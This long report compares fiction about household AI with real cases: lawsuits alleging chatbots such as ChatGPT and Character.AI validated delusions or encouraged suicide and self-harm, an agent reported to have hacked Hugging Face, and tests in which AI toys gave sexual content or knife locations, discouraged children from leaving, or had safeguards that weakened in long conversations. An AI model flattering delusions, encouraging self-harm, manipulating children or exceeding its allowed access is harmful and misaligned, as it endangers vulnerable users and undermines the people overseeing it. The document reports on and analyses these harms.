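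In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Each estate has sued OpenAI. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. His mother's estate alleges that the chatbot convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

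The suit over his mother's death is one of the twelve in San Francisco, while the suit over his own is in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt the federal case, arguing that it was too similar to the state case. Daily Journal (2026) reported that Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. His decision was procedural, and neither court has ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

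These allegations are the closest to "Liar!", since they describe a machine that confirms what its user already believes. But Asimov's characters want to believe something pleasant, and they soon meet the people who can correct them. Soelberg's alleged delusion was a frightening one about the person he lived with. If the allegation is true, a system that agrees with its user can reinforce fear as well as vanity, a possibility Asimov's story doesn't suggest.

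Google faces similar lawsuits over its chatbot, Gemini. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that a father sued in March 2026, alleging that Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Google responded that Gemini had told the son it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

In a newer case, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina allege that Gemini, on her school-issued laptop, drew her into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide, as Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports. The case has moved to a federal court in California. In early November 2026, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* described similar allegations against Google about a girl of the same age, probably in the same case.

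### How many users are in crisis?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. TechCrunch summarised the second figure as more than a million people talking to ChatGPT about suicide each week, but the number who mention suicide at all could be higher, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent.

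These estimates are uncertain even as counts. OpenAI wrote the definitions, used software to search for matching conversations and warned that such rare events are hard to measure. Its categories can overlap, so adding the two numbers could count some people twice.

These percentages don't show whether ChatGPT caused users' suicidal thoughts. About 5% of American adults report in surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many such people among them even if it had no effect on anyone. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in crisis. It may have helped some of them and harmed others, and the percentages would include both groups.

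OpenAI has data that could help show whether a flattering chatbot causes delusions. It released the flattering version of GPT-4o to users over a short period and then withdrew it, so it could check whether signs of delusion rose more among people who received it early than among those still using the old version. A few days may be too short for a delusion to develop, however.

OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave undesirable answers in these areas 65–80% less often than before. Clinicians helped define what counted as undesirable, but when several of them judged the same answer, they agreed only 71–77% of the time, so even specialists often differ about what a chatbot should say to someone in crisis.

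### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Reports of such cases multiplied in 2025, and journalists began to call the condition "AI psychosis". It isn't a recognised diagnosis, and clinicians disagree about the name and the cause.

Some object that the name is too broad. James MacCabe, a psychiatrist at King's College London, has pointed out that the reported cases mainly involve delusions, while psychosis usually covers much more, such as hearing voices and disordered thinking. He would prefer a term that refers only to delusions.

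The disagreement about whether chatbots cause mania or psychosis is harder to settle. A person entering a manic episode may sleep little and write for hours, so heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom. Delusions have also long involved the technology of their time, and people with psychosis believed that radios and televisions were sending them messages before chatbots existed. On this view, a patient who now talks about ChatGPT might have become just as ill without it.

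But a chatbot, unlike a radio, can respond to a delusion, add details and congratulate the user on noticing what everyone else missed. Sycophancy makes this more likely. Pierre and colleagues published a case that shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

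Østergaard's group later searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases. It also couldn't establish how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. Studies that follow people over time and record their sleep, drug use, earlier symptoms and chats would give better evidence than more case reports.

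Under California law, a company can be liable for an injury if its product was a substantial factor in causing it, even when illness or other people also contributed. A jury could therefore find against OpenAI without deciding that ChatGPT can make a healthy person psychotic.

Voinea and colleagues argue that a company can be morally responsible for harm it could broadly foresee, even without perfect control over what its chatbot says. Critics have dismissed attempts to blame AI companies as "a moral panic based on shaky evidence", a phrase the paper quotes from press coverage of the Setzer case. Voinea and colleagues say most people who love a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe, much like readers moved by a novel, and aren't deluded. But a chatbot invents the story together with its user, and its maker can monitor the conversations and change how it behaves, whereas a novelist can't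 change a book while someone is reading it.

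## Did fiction foresee that companies would listen in and hide what they knew?

Fiction foresaw devices that listen at home and companies that put sales ahead of safety, but the fictional companies are usually covering up a crime. Real companies have let strangers hear private recordings and released chatbots with known weaknesses. Much of the evidence was public at the time, and some came from the companies themselves.

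### Spies, reckless makers and doors that charge

In Steven Soderbergh's film *Kimi* (2022), the maker of a smart speaker employs people to listen to commands that the software misunderstood. One of them, Angela Childs, hears a recording in which loud music partly covers what sounds like an attack on a woman. Other recordings lead her to the company's chief executive, who had the woman killed. The company is about to go public, so the manager who hears Angela's report stalls, and hired men come after her.

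Shinichi Hoshi had written about eavesdropping at home half a century earlier. In *Voice Net*, the telephone network learns residents' secrets from their calls and uses those secrets to control people, without any executive directing it.

Other stories are about companies that let a dangerous product loose. In the Russian series *Better Than Us* (2018), a robot firm imports an advanced robot, Arisa, which kills a man and then joins a family. The firm hides the killing and tries to get Arisa back. There is less of a conspiracy in *M3GAN*, where the head of the toy company wants to beat his competitors and the doll's inventor hasn't finished its safeguards. Late in the film, the doll accuses her of installing a learning system she barely understood and hoping it would work things out for itself.

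The best-known story about a home that demands payment is Philip K. Dick's *Ubik* (1969). Joe Chip can't leave his flat because the door charges five cents to open and he has no change. He insists the money is only a tip, but his purchase contract requires him to pay it. When he starts taking the lock apart with a knife, the door threatens to sue him.

In two stories, the companies don't need secrets because their contracts give them all the power they want. In Cory Doctorow's "Unauthorized Bread" (2019), Salima, a refugee in Boston, has a toaster that accepts only bread from approved bakers. When the manufacturer goes bankrupt, the toaster stops working. Salima learns to alter its software and teaches her neighbours to do the same, but the company comes back and could catch them. In the *Black Mirror* episode "Common People" (2025), a start-up keeps a teacher called Amanda alive by running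 part of her brain on its servers for $300 a month. Later she starts reciting advertisements mid-conversation, and her husband has to pay for a more expensive plan to stop them.

### Who listened to household recordings?

In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that thousands of people around the world were listening to Alexa recordings for Amazon. They transcribed and labelled the recordings to help Amazon improve its speech recognition. Some reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. Two workers in Romania heard what they believed was a sexual assault. They said they asked for guidance and were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. Amazon replied that its staff reviewed an extremely small sample, couldn't directly identify customers and had procedures for distressing recordings.

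Journalists soon found similar programmes at Google and Apple. The Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 clips leaked by a Google contractor, and in 153 of them nobody seemed to have said the wake phrase. Apple apologised in August 2019 and promised to keep Siri recordings only from people who agreed.

*Kimi* very closely matches Amazon's use of human reviewers, including the reviewer who overhears an assault, but it came out three years after Bloomberg's report, so it can't count as a prediction. *Voice Net* can count as one, but it matches only the outcome, because Hoshi's network listens in order to control people, while Amazon's reviewers listened to correct transcripts.

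Amazon's help pages told customers that it used their requests to train its speech systems, so the company hadn't exactly hidden the reviewers. But a customer could easily read this without realizing that people listened to the recordings.

Four cases over household devices have since ended in payments.

| Product | Sum | Main allegation | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Alexa (US Federal Trade Commission, 2023) | $25 million | Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely and did not fully honour parents' requests to delete them | Denied breaking the law |
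| Ring cameras, owned by Amazon (Federal Trade Commission, 2023) | $5.8 million | Staff and contractors could watch customers' private videos, and weak security let hackers in | Denied breaking the law |
| Apple's Siri (class action, settlement announced in 2025) | $95 million | Siri recorded people who had not called it, and Apple shared recordings with outsiders | Denied wrongdoing |
| Google Assistant (class action, settlement announced in 2026) | $68 million | The assistant recorded people who had not called it, and Google used the recordings for advertising | Denied wrongdoing |

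No trial tested these allegations, and the sums are a poor guide to how serious they were. In 2023 Amazon took in $25 million about every 23 minutes, so paying was probably cheaper than going to trial. Apple also denied ever using Siri recordings to build marketing profiles. Researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played more than 100 hours of television to several speaker models and found no sign of the continuous recording that many people suspect, though ordinary dialogue repeatedly activated the speakers by mistake.

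The Ring case comes closest to a company secret. The Commission alleged that every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, had access to customers' videos whether they needed it or not. In 2017 one employee watched thousands of recordings of women, many from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. When a colleague reported him, the Commission said, a supervisor at first considered it normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts. A company in a film would have destroyed its logs, but the Commission alleged that Ring hadn't kept track of who watched what, and so couldn't tell how often employees had done this.

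Some losses of privacy happen openly. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that let owners of certain Echo speakers process their requests on the device instead of sending recordings to Amazon. It emailed the people who used the setting to tell them.

No company is known to have suppressed a household recording to protect one of its own executives, as happens in *Kimi*. The real disputes have been about when a company should hand over the recordings it has. After a man died at a house in Arkansas in 2015, Amazon went to court to resist a warrant for recordings from an Echo there, citing its customer's privacy and free speech. It handed them over when the defendant consented, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

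In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over messages about violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that employees had debated whether to call the police. The company decided that the messages didn't show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI's employees and the reviewers in Romania had found something alarming, and in both cases company policy was not to act on it. However, a company that reported every violent message would send police to the homes of many innocent people, such as crime writers, and people in distress might stop confiding in its chatbot.

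### How private chats became public

Chatbot conversations have mostly leaked through ordinary design mistakes. In July 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google search results, some about trauma or mental health. Users had created links to share their chats and ticked a box that made them discoverable, apparently without realising what that meant. OpenAI removed the option and acknowledged that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. The following month, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Its share button created a public page without warning the user.

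Other leaks came from databases that developers had left open. In October 2025, the security site Cybernews reported that two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had exposed more than 43 million messages from over 400,000 users. Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that a badly configured database had let a researcher reach about 300 million messages in the app Chat & Ask AI. Its maker, Codeway, fixed the fault within hours. The researcher's discovery doesn't show whether anyone else had read the messages.

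Courts can also order companies to give users' conversations to outsiders. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other publishers, which are suing it over copyright. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds.

The listeners in *Kimi* and *Voice Net* pay attention to what they hear, but in these leaks strangers could find a user's secrets without anyone at the company taking an interest in them. Joe's look-up service in Leinster's story is closer to these leaks. It matches the outcome but not the cause, because Leinster blames one freak machine and the real causes were a share button and an unlocked database.

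### What did companies know about their chatbots?

The clearest document to come out so far is a set of Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say. Reuters reported on the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed plainly false medical advice, on the grounds that no policy required information to be accurate.

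Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. The rules were secret, and parents would have wanted to know about them. But the staff who wrote them were deciding which behaviour to accept and recording that decision, not covering up a fault in the chatbots.

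New Mexico, which has sued Meta over child safety, obtained other internal documents in which safety staff object to companion chatbots that could have romantic conversations with minors. The documents became public in January 2026. The state alleges that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access anyway. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively.

Kentucky has made similar accusations against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Its suit, filed on 8 January 2026, was the first by a state over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The public version had long passages blacked out, including most of the chatbot replies the state relied on. Nine months later, Attorney General Russell Coleman filed an unredacted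 version.

Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reported some of the material that had been redacted. The state alleges that in 2025 one chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their looks and recommended starvation, and that another encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. The circumstances of these chats are unclear. The filing doesn't give every user's age, but the state alleges that some were children. Character.AI didn't immediately comment, but it has said that it prioritises users' safety. In October 2026, Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get similar replies from the app and failed. The company had added safeguards by then, so the test doesn't show what its chatbots wrote in 2025.

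In March 2025, a user emailed Character.AI's help centre to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had received a warning. Senior staff may not have read it, though, since the service had more than 20 million users a month and its help centre presumably received a lot of mail.

Much of Kentucky's argument about Character.AI's founders comes from what they published or told interviewers. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the state's attorney general points out that both men had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation that Google decided not to release. A February 2022 paper they co-wrote about LaMDA listed safety work still to do. Kentucky alleges that they hadn't finished that work when Character.AI opened to the public seven months later.

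The state also quotes 2023 interviews in which Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that can say anything, whereas a start-up can move faster. He compared the field to alchemy and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". The doll in *M3GAN* accuses its inventor of much the same attitude. Shazeer's remarks are evidence of haste, but they don't establish that he expected anyone to get hurt, and the state selected them from much longer conversations.

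Kentucky alleges that the defendants "knew or should have known" about users' vulnerabilities. This common legal phrase covers carelessness as well as deliberate concealment, so the state could win without proving that anyone hid what they knew. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, isn't a defendant. It repeated to Horwitz that it hadn't developed Character.AI.

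### The states' suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight complaints share large identical passages because the states coordinated them and have the same lawyers. The eight suits therefore aren't eight separate investigations. Bernard and Hendrix describe Florida's concerns as similar.

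The states' main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged paranoia, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence or suicide, much as families allege in their own suits. They also accuse OpenAI of building a façade of safety, including its origins as a non-profit, a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say it didn't keep, and the age ratings it claimed for its app. Meanwhile, they allege, the company ignored warnings from whistleblowers and rushed from one model to the next without enough testing.

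Most of the façade came to light without a leak. OpenAI changed its corporate structure in public, and anyone could look up the app's age rating. The states' allegations about agents also rest partly on what OpenAI itself disclosed about a July 2026 incident, in which one of its AI agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

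Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) summarises one of the states' accusations as a failure to adequately disclose known risks. This is the accusation that could support a claim of a cover-up. To prove it, the states would have to show what OpenAI's staff knew when the company made its promises. Internal emails and test results could provide that evidence, but these cases have only just begun.

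OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are better than those in many competing products. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said it requires a parent's permission for users under 18, that outside experts review its policies, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average can hide a small group who spend hours on it, and the lawsuits are about people in severe trouble rather than typical users.

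According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all of the states' examples may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of the new version's protections didn't work as intended.

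### Is this a cover-up?

Companies have tried to keep employees quiet, though with contracts rather than hired killers. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company dropped it and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in its virtual reality products, which Meta denied. The testimony is a reason not to dismiss the cover-up plot as just a thriller convention, although it concerned virtual reality rather than household AI.

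However, AI companies have often described the dangers themselves. The LaMDA paper warned that people might attribute a personality to such a system, and that someone could misuse it to deceive or manipulate them. In August 2024, OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-4o with a section on emotional reliance, noting that some early testers had talked to the model as if they were bonding with it. That was eight months before the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, and a year before users mourned GPT-4o's removal.

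These cases differ most from the films in that publication didn't prevent the harm. Angela only has to get the recording past her employer and to the police, but OpenAI's report was on its website all along. The cover-up plot is an outcome match because both the film companies and the real ones, if the allegations are true, put a product into people's homes despite warnings, though exposing a secret would have been enough to stop the harm only in the films. *M3GAN* is a closer match. Its company rushes a poorly understood machine to market because a competitor might get there first, which is a cause match for what Kentucky and the eight states allege.

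However, a safety report on a company's website does little to warn parents, since few people read one before they download an app. The states can argue that such reports prove the company knew of a danger and left it out of its advertising, while the companies can argue that they didn't hide a risk they published. A court could accept both points, since a company may be candid with researchers and much less so with customers.

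The record is also biased towards the view that little was secret, because a successful cover-up would leave nothing to read. Kentucky's examples remained redacted for nine months in a case that was already public. The companies settled the best-known family's suit against Character.AI before a jury could see any evidence. Perhaps the remaining cases will reveal a memo documenting a cover-up like the one in *Kimi*. The evidence released so far is mostly about staff who saw a danger, weighed it against growth or users' enjoyment of the product, and went ahead.

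### What happens when the company controls the door?

Dick's talking door has a fairly close real counterpart. In May 2020, the American company Wink gave owners of its smart home hub, which controlled locks, lights and thermostats, one week to start paying $4.99 a month or lose the use of its app and voice commands. After an outcry, Wink postponed the charge until the summer. Customers could still open their doors with a key, and the hub was hardly an AI. But the cause was the same as in *Ubik*, because the household device was still subject to its maker's terms after someone had bought it.

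"Common People" is further from real products. Amanda's advertisements are frightening because they come out in her own voice and she doesn't know she is saying them. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, for US users on its free and cheapest paid plans. The company labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and says they don't influence what the chatbot writes.

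The toaster in "Unauthorized Bread" has turned out to be the most useful comparison, because its maker fails. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice that the company reproduced on its blog. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and told users that it would close the service if nobody made a suitable offer. People attached to one of its characters could lose it if the company closed, as Salima lost the use of her toaster, and they had no way to repair it themselves.

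The bankruptcy doesn't prove that lawsuits caused the company to fail. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed the high cost of developing its product. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed those costs alongside potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, without separating their effects.

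Disney was the most surprising bidder. In 2025, its lawyers ordered Character.AI to remove Disney characters, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. A year later, Disney offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) confirmed.

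Within two days of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general had asked the court to protect users in any sale. They were worried about the company's store of private conversations, many about mental health and relationships. They also warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' use, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). None of the stories about eavesdropping companies addresses what happens to the recordings when the company runs out of money.

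On 2 December, Character.ai named the winning bidders in its bankruptcy auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition is to buy the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney gets its licence and some of the company's legal claims. The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and the deal covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

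The company denied reports that it was selling personal data to a data buyer. It said chat histories would move with the app so people could continue their conversations, and that accounts belonging to under-18s would not move. Excluding those accounts depends on knowing who is under 18, and Kentucky alleges that until late 2025 the app accepted whatever date of birth a user typed in.

Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company, though a state can usually go on enforcing its consumer protection laws. But anyone who later wins damages from the company may find very little left, because the two bids together come to little more than the lowest figure for its debts. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. Until the sale closes, users can still download their conversations or delete their accounts, options Salima did not have with her toaster.

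## Did fiction foresee what AI products would do to children?

Writers foresaw that children would become attached to machines that look after them, and that tired adults would let it happen. In the best-known stories the attachment leads to murder, which has not happened with real AI toys. The most frequently reported real harms to children are sexual, and stories about household AI barely covered them.

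### The nursery and the doll

In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), George and Lydia Hadley own a house that cooks their meals, ties their shoes and rocks their children to sleep. The nursery walls show lifelike scenes of whatever the children, Peter and Wendy, imagine. Lately they imagine only African grassland, where lions are eating something. A psychologist advises the Hadleys to shut the room down because the children now care more for it than for their parents. George switches everything off, but the children scream until he turns the nursery back on for one more minute. They then lock their parents inside, where the lions have become real and kill them.

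In *M3GAN*, a toy designer named Gemma takes in her niece Cady after Cady's parents die in a car crash. Gemma is behind on a project and doesn't know how to talk to a grieving child, so she gives Cady her prototype doll, M3GAN. The doll comforts Cady, sings to her and reminds her to flush the toilet. A therapist warns Gemma that Cady may be bonding with the doll instead of with her, and when Gemma takes it away, Cady hits her. By then M3GAN has killed a neighbour and a boy who bullied Cady, because Gemma told it to protect Cady from harm without setting any limits.

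A story about a child's attachment to a machine can work without a killing. In Isaac Asimov's "Robbie" (1940), a mother gets rid of a robot nursemaid because her daughter won't play with other children. The girl never stops missing it, and the robot later saves her life. In *Toy Story 5*, the only harm the tablet does is to take a girl's attention away from her toys. That film earned $1.15 billion, more than six times as much as *M3GAN*, so the gentler version has probably reached more families.

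### What do the reported incidents involve?

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. After a pilot round, two researchers read each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They labelled each incident with one main harm to the child, one wider harm to society and one main failure, meaning whatever led most directly to the harm.

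| Main harm to the child | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and identity | 475 | Sexualised depictions (316), sexual exploitation (131) |
| Psychological | 409 | Compulsive use (79), self-harm (69), worsening health (66) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Wrongful discipline, manipulation |
| Physical | 85 | Injury, death |
| Privacy | 75 | Leaked recordings or images |

Another 40 incidents fell into smaller categories, and 112 reports were too vague to classify. Many of the cases did not involve household AI. In one, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student.

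Faults in the AI itself, such as unreliable or invented answers, were the main failure in only 196 incidents (15%). In 779 (59%), the main failure was in how people had designed, supervised or placed the product, for example by offering a chatbot for adults where children would use it. Deliberate or improper use accounted for 297. This suggests that "The Veldt", in which a nursery works exactly as its makers promised, is closer to the usual pattern than a film about a defective doll. But the researchers agreed less about failures than about harms (0.67 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they treat the failure counts as provisional.

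They also warn that news reports favour sudden, alarming events over slow harms, so the table can't show that sexual harm is more common than dependence. The collection doesn't include any child's own account.

### Have machines taken a parent's place?

GovTech's *California Lawmakers Worry AI Chatbots Harming Teens* reports that 72% of the 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey had used an AI companion, and 52% did so at least a few times a month. A third used companions for social interaction or relationships, including practising conversation, getting mental health support and flirting. However, 80% of the teenagers who used companions said they spent more time with real friends than with companions. A Pew Research Center survey later in 2025 found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily, though these figures include use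 for homework.

For younger children, the nearest thing to M3GAN is an AI toy. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports that nearly half of parents had bought one or considered it by January 2026, and that many hoped it would help their children learn or behave well. Gemma's doll, with its reminders about the toilet, parodies that hope.

Some toys have also discouraged children from leaving. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for its safety report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), but one couldn't stay online long enough to test. Another, a small wheeled robot called Miko 3 that its maker recommends for ages 5 to 10, told a researcher it "would feel very sad if you went away". When a researcher said they wanted to play with friends, it put on a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company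 intended this. The robot also gave out "gems" for playing every day and suggested activities that needed a paid subscription.

*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that a year later, Miko 3 protested less often when researchers ended a conversation, and parents could switch its chatbot off completely. Household AI is much easier to switch off in real life than in the films. When a researcher asked Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio, whether they could turn it off, the toy said it loved hanging out with them and told them to press its power button.

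The cause of attachment in *M3GAN* matches the one documented for older children. Cady gets attached because the doll always has time for her and acts like a friend, and friendly, constantly available chatbots encourage attachment in much the same way. Jiao and colleagues name overreliance or misleadingly human-like design as the main failure in 146 incidents, and families make similar allegations in lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. For small children, tests have found products designed in ways that encourage attachment, but the effect has not yet been shown. In Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), testers rated the risk of three toys as "Unacceptable", partly because of features that create emotional attachment, but nobody has followed children who grew up with such toys.

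No documented case yet bears out the stronger claim in "The Veldt", that children come to prefer the machine to their parents, though such a case could easily go unreported. Toys have taken over small parts of a parent's job. Asked about the Bible with its user's age set to 5, Miko 3 called it "a mix of history and imagination", and many parents would rather discuss that subject themselves. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a US Senate committee that bots which interfere with the bond between young children and their caregivers have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences", but this was an expert's warning rather than a research finding.

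### Has an AI toy hurt anyone?

Fiction has murderous dolls, but there is no documented case of an AI toy attacking anyone. Most AI toys are stuffed animals with a speaker inside and have no way to attack. They can still tell a child to do something dangerous, as Amazon's Alexa voice assistant did in 2021. When a ten-year-old girl asked it for a challenge, it told her to touch a live plug with a penny, a dare it had found on the web. She wasn't hurt.

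In the real case closest to Bradbury's ending, which Jiao and colleagues include in their collection, a companion chatbot suggested that a teenager kill his parents. This is probably the Texas case in which parents allege that, after their 17-year-old son complained about limits on his screen time, a Character.AI chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The son killed nobody. If the allegation is true, the chatbot echoed a child's anger about the same kind of restriction that enrages Peter and Wendy, though it had no aim of its own.

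Talking toys used to be more predictable. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, picked its replies from thousands of prewritten lines, so the company knew everything the doll could say. Current AI toys send the child's words to a language model, often one built for adults, and speak its answer. The toymaker adds instructions and filters to keep the answers suitable.

These safeguards worked fairly well in PIRG's short conversations, in which the toys often changed the subject or told the researcher to ask a grown-up. In longer conversations, lasting between ten minutes and an hour, Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, became sexually explicit. In one, a researcher who had been discussing the cartoon *Peppa Pig* mentioned "kink", and the bear described several varieties and asked which would be most fun to explore. In another, it brought up role play between teachers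 and students, and between parents and children, without prompting on those themes. It also told researchers where to look for knives and pills. When the researchers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

Miko 3 did better partly because it usually didn't remember the previous question, so a conversation had little chance to drift. A toy that remembers more is better company, but its safeguards have to work over longer conversations.

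The testers were adults, and some questioned the toys persistently. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. Their tests show what a toy can say but don't measure how often children hear it.

### What did the companies do?

Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker, FoloToy, for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Combs (2025) reported that FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys for a time and changed the bear after an internal safety audit. The changes seem to have worked, since Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats when PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

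Other toys had the same problem as Kumma. A plastic bunny from Alilo, which sellers advertise for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although the company had promised a rigorous review after the first year. A stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters also became less reliable as the conversation went on.

In *M3GAN*, one inventor builds the doll and its mind, so she is clearly responsible for testing them. Responsibility for a real toy is split between the toymaker and the company that supplies the model. OpenAI told PIRG that children under 13 may not use its models, yet it lets toymakers build products on them for much younger children, provided they keep minors safe. Futurism's *Model Behavior* describes a later PIRG report, which found that leading AI companies do little to check how paying developers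 use their models. Miko says it avoids this problem by using its own conversational model, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*.

Shops have acted more broadly. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had flagged in November 2026 (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). By early December, Amazon had removed most children's chatbot toys and required brands to get approval before selling more. It also said it would stop selling them in California when a state ban takes effect (KQED, *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*). The title of Tangermann (2026), *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, refers to the killer doll in *Child's Play*, but all the incidents in the article are conversations.

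### Sexual content and age checks

Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 1,331 incidents, or a third. In 2023, for example, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nudes, then shared them. The girls had never used the app. In stories about household AI, the machine usually threatens the people who live with it, so the plot has no obvious place for a victim who never uses it.

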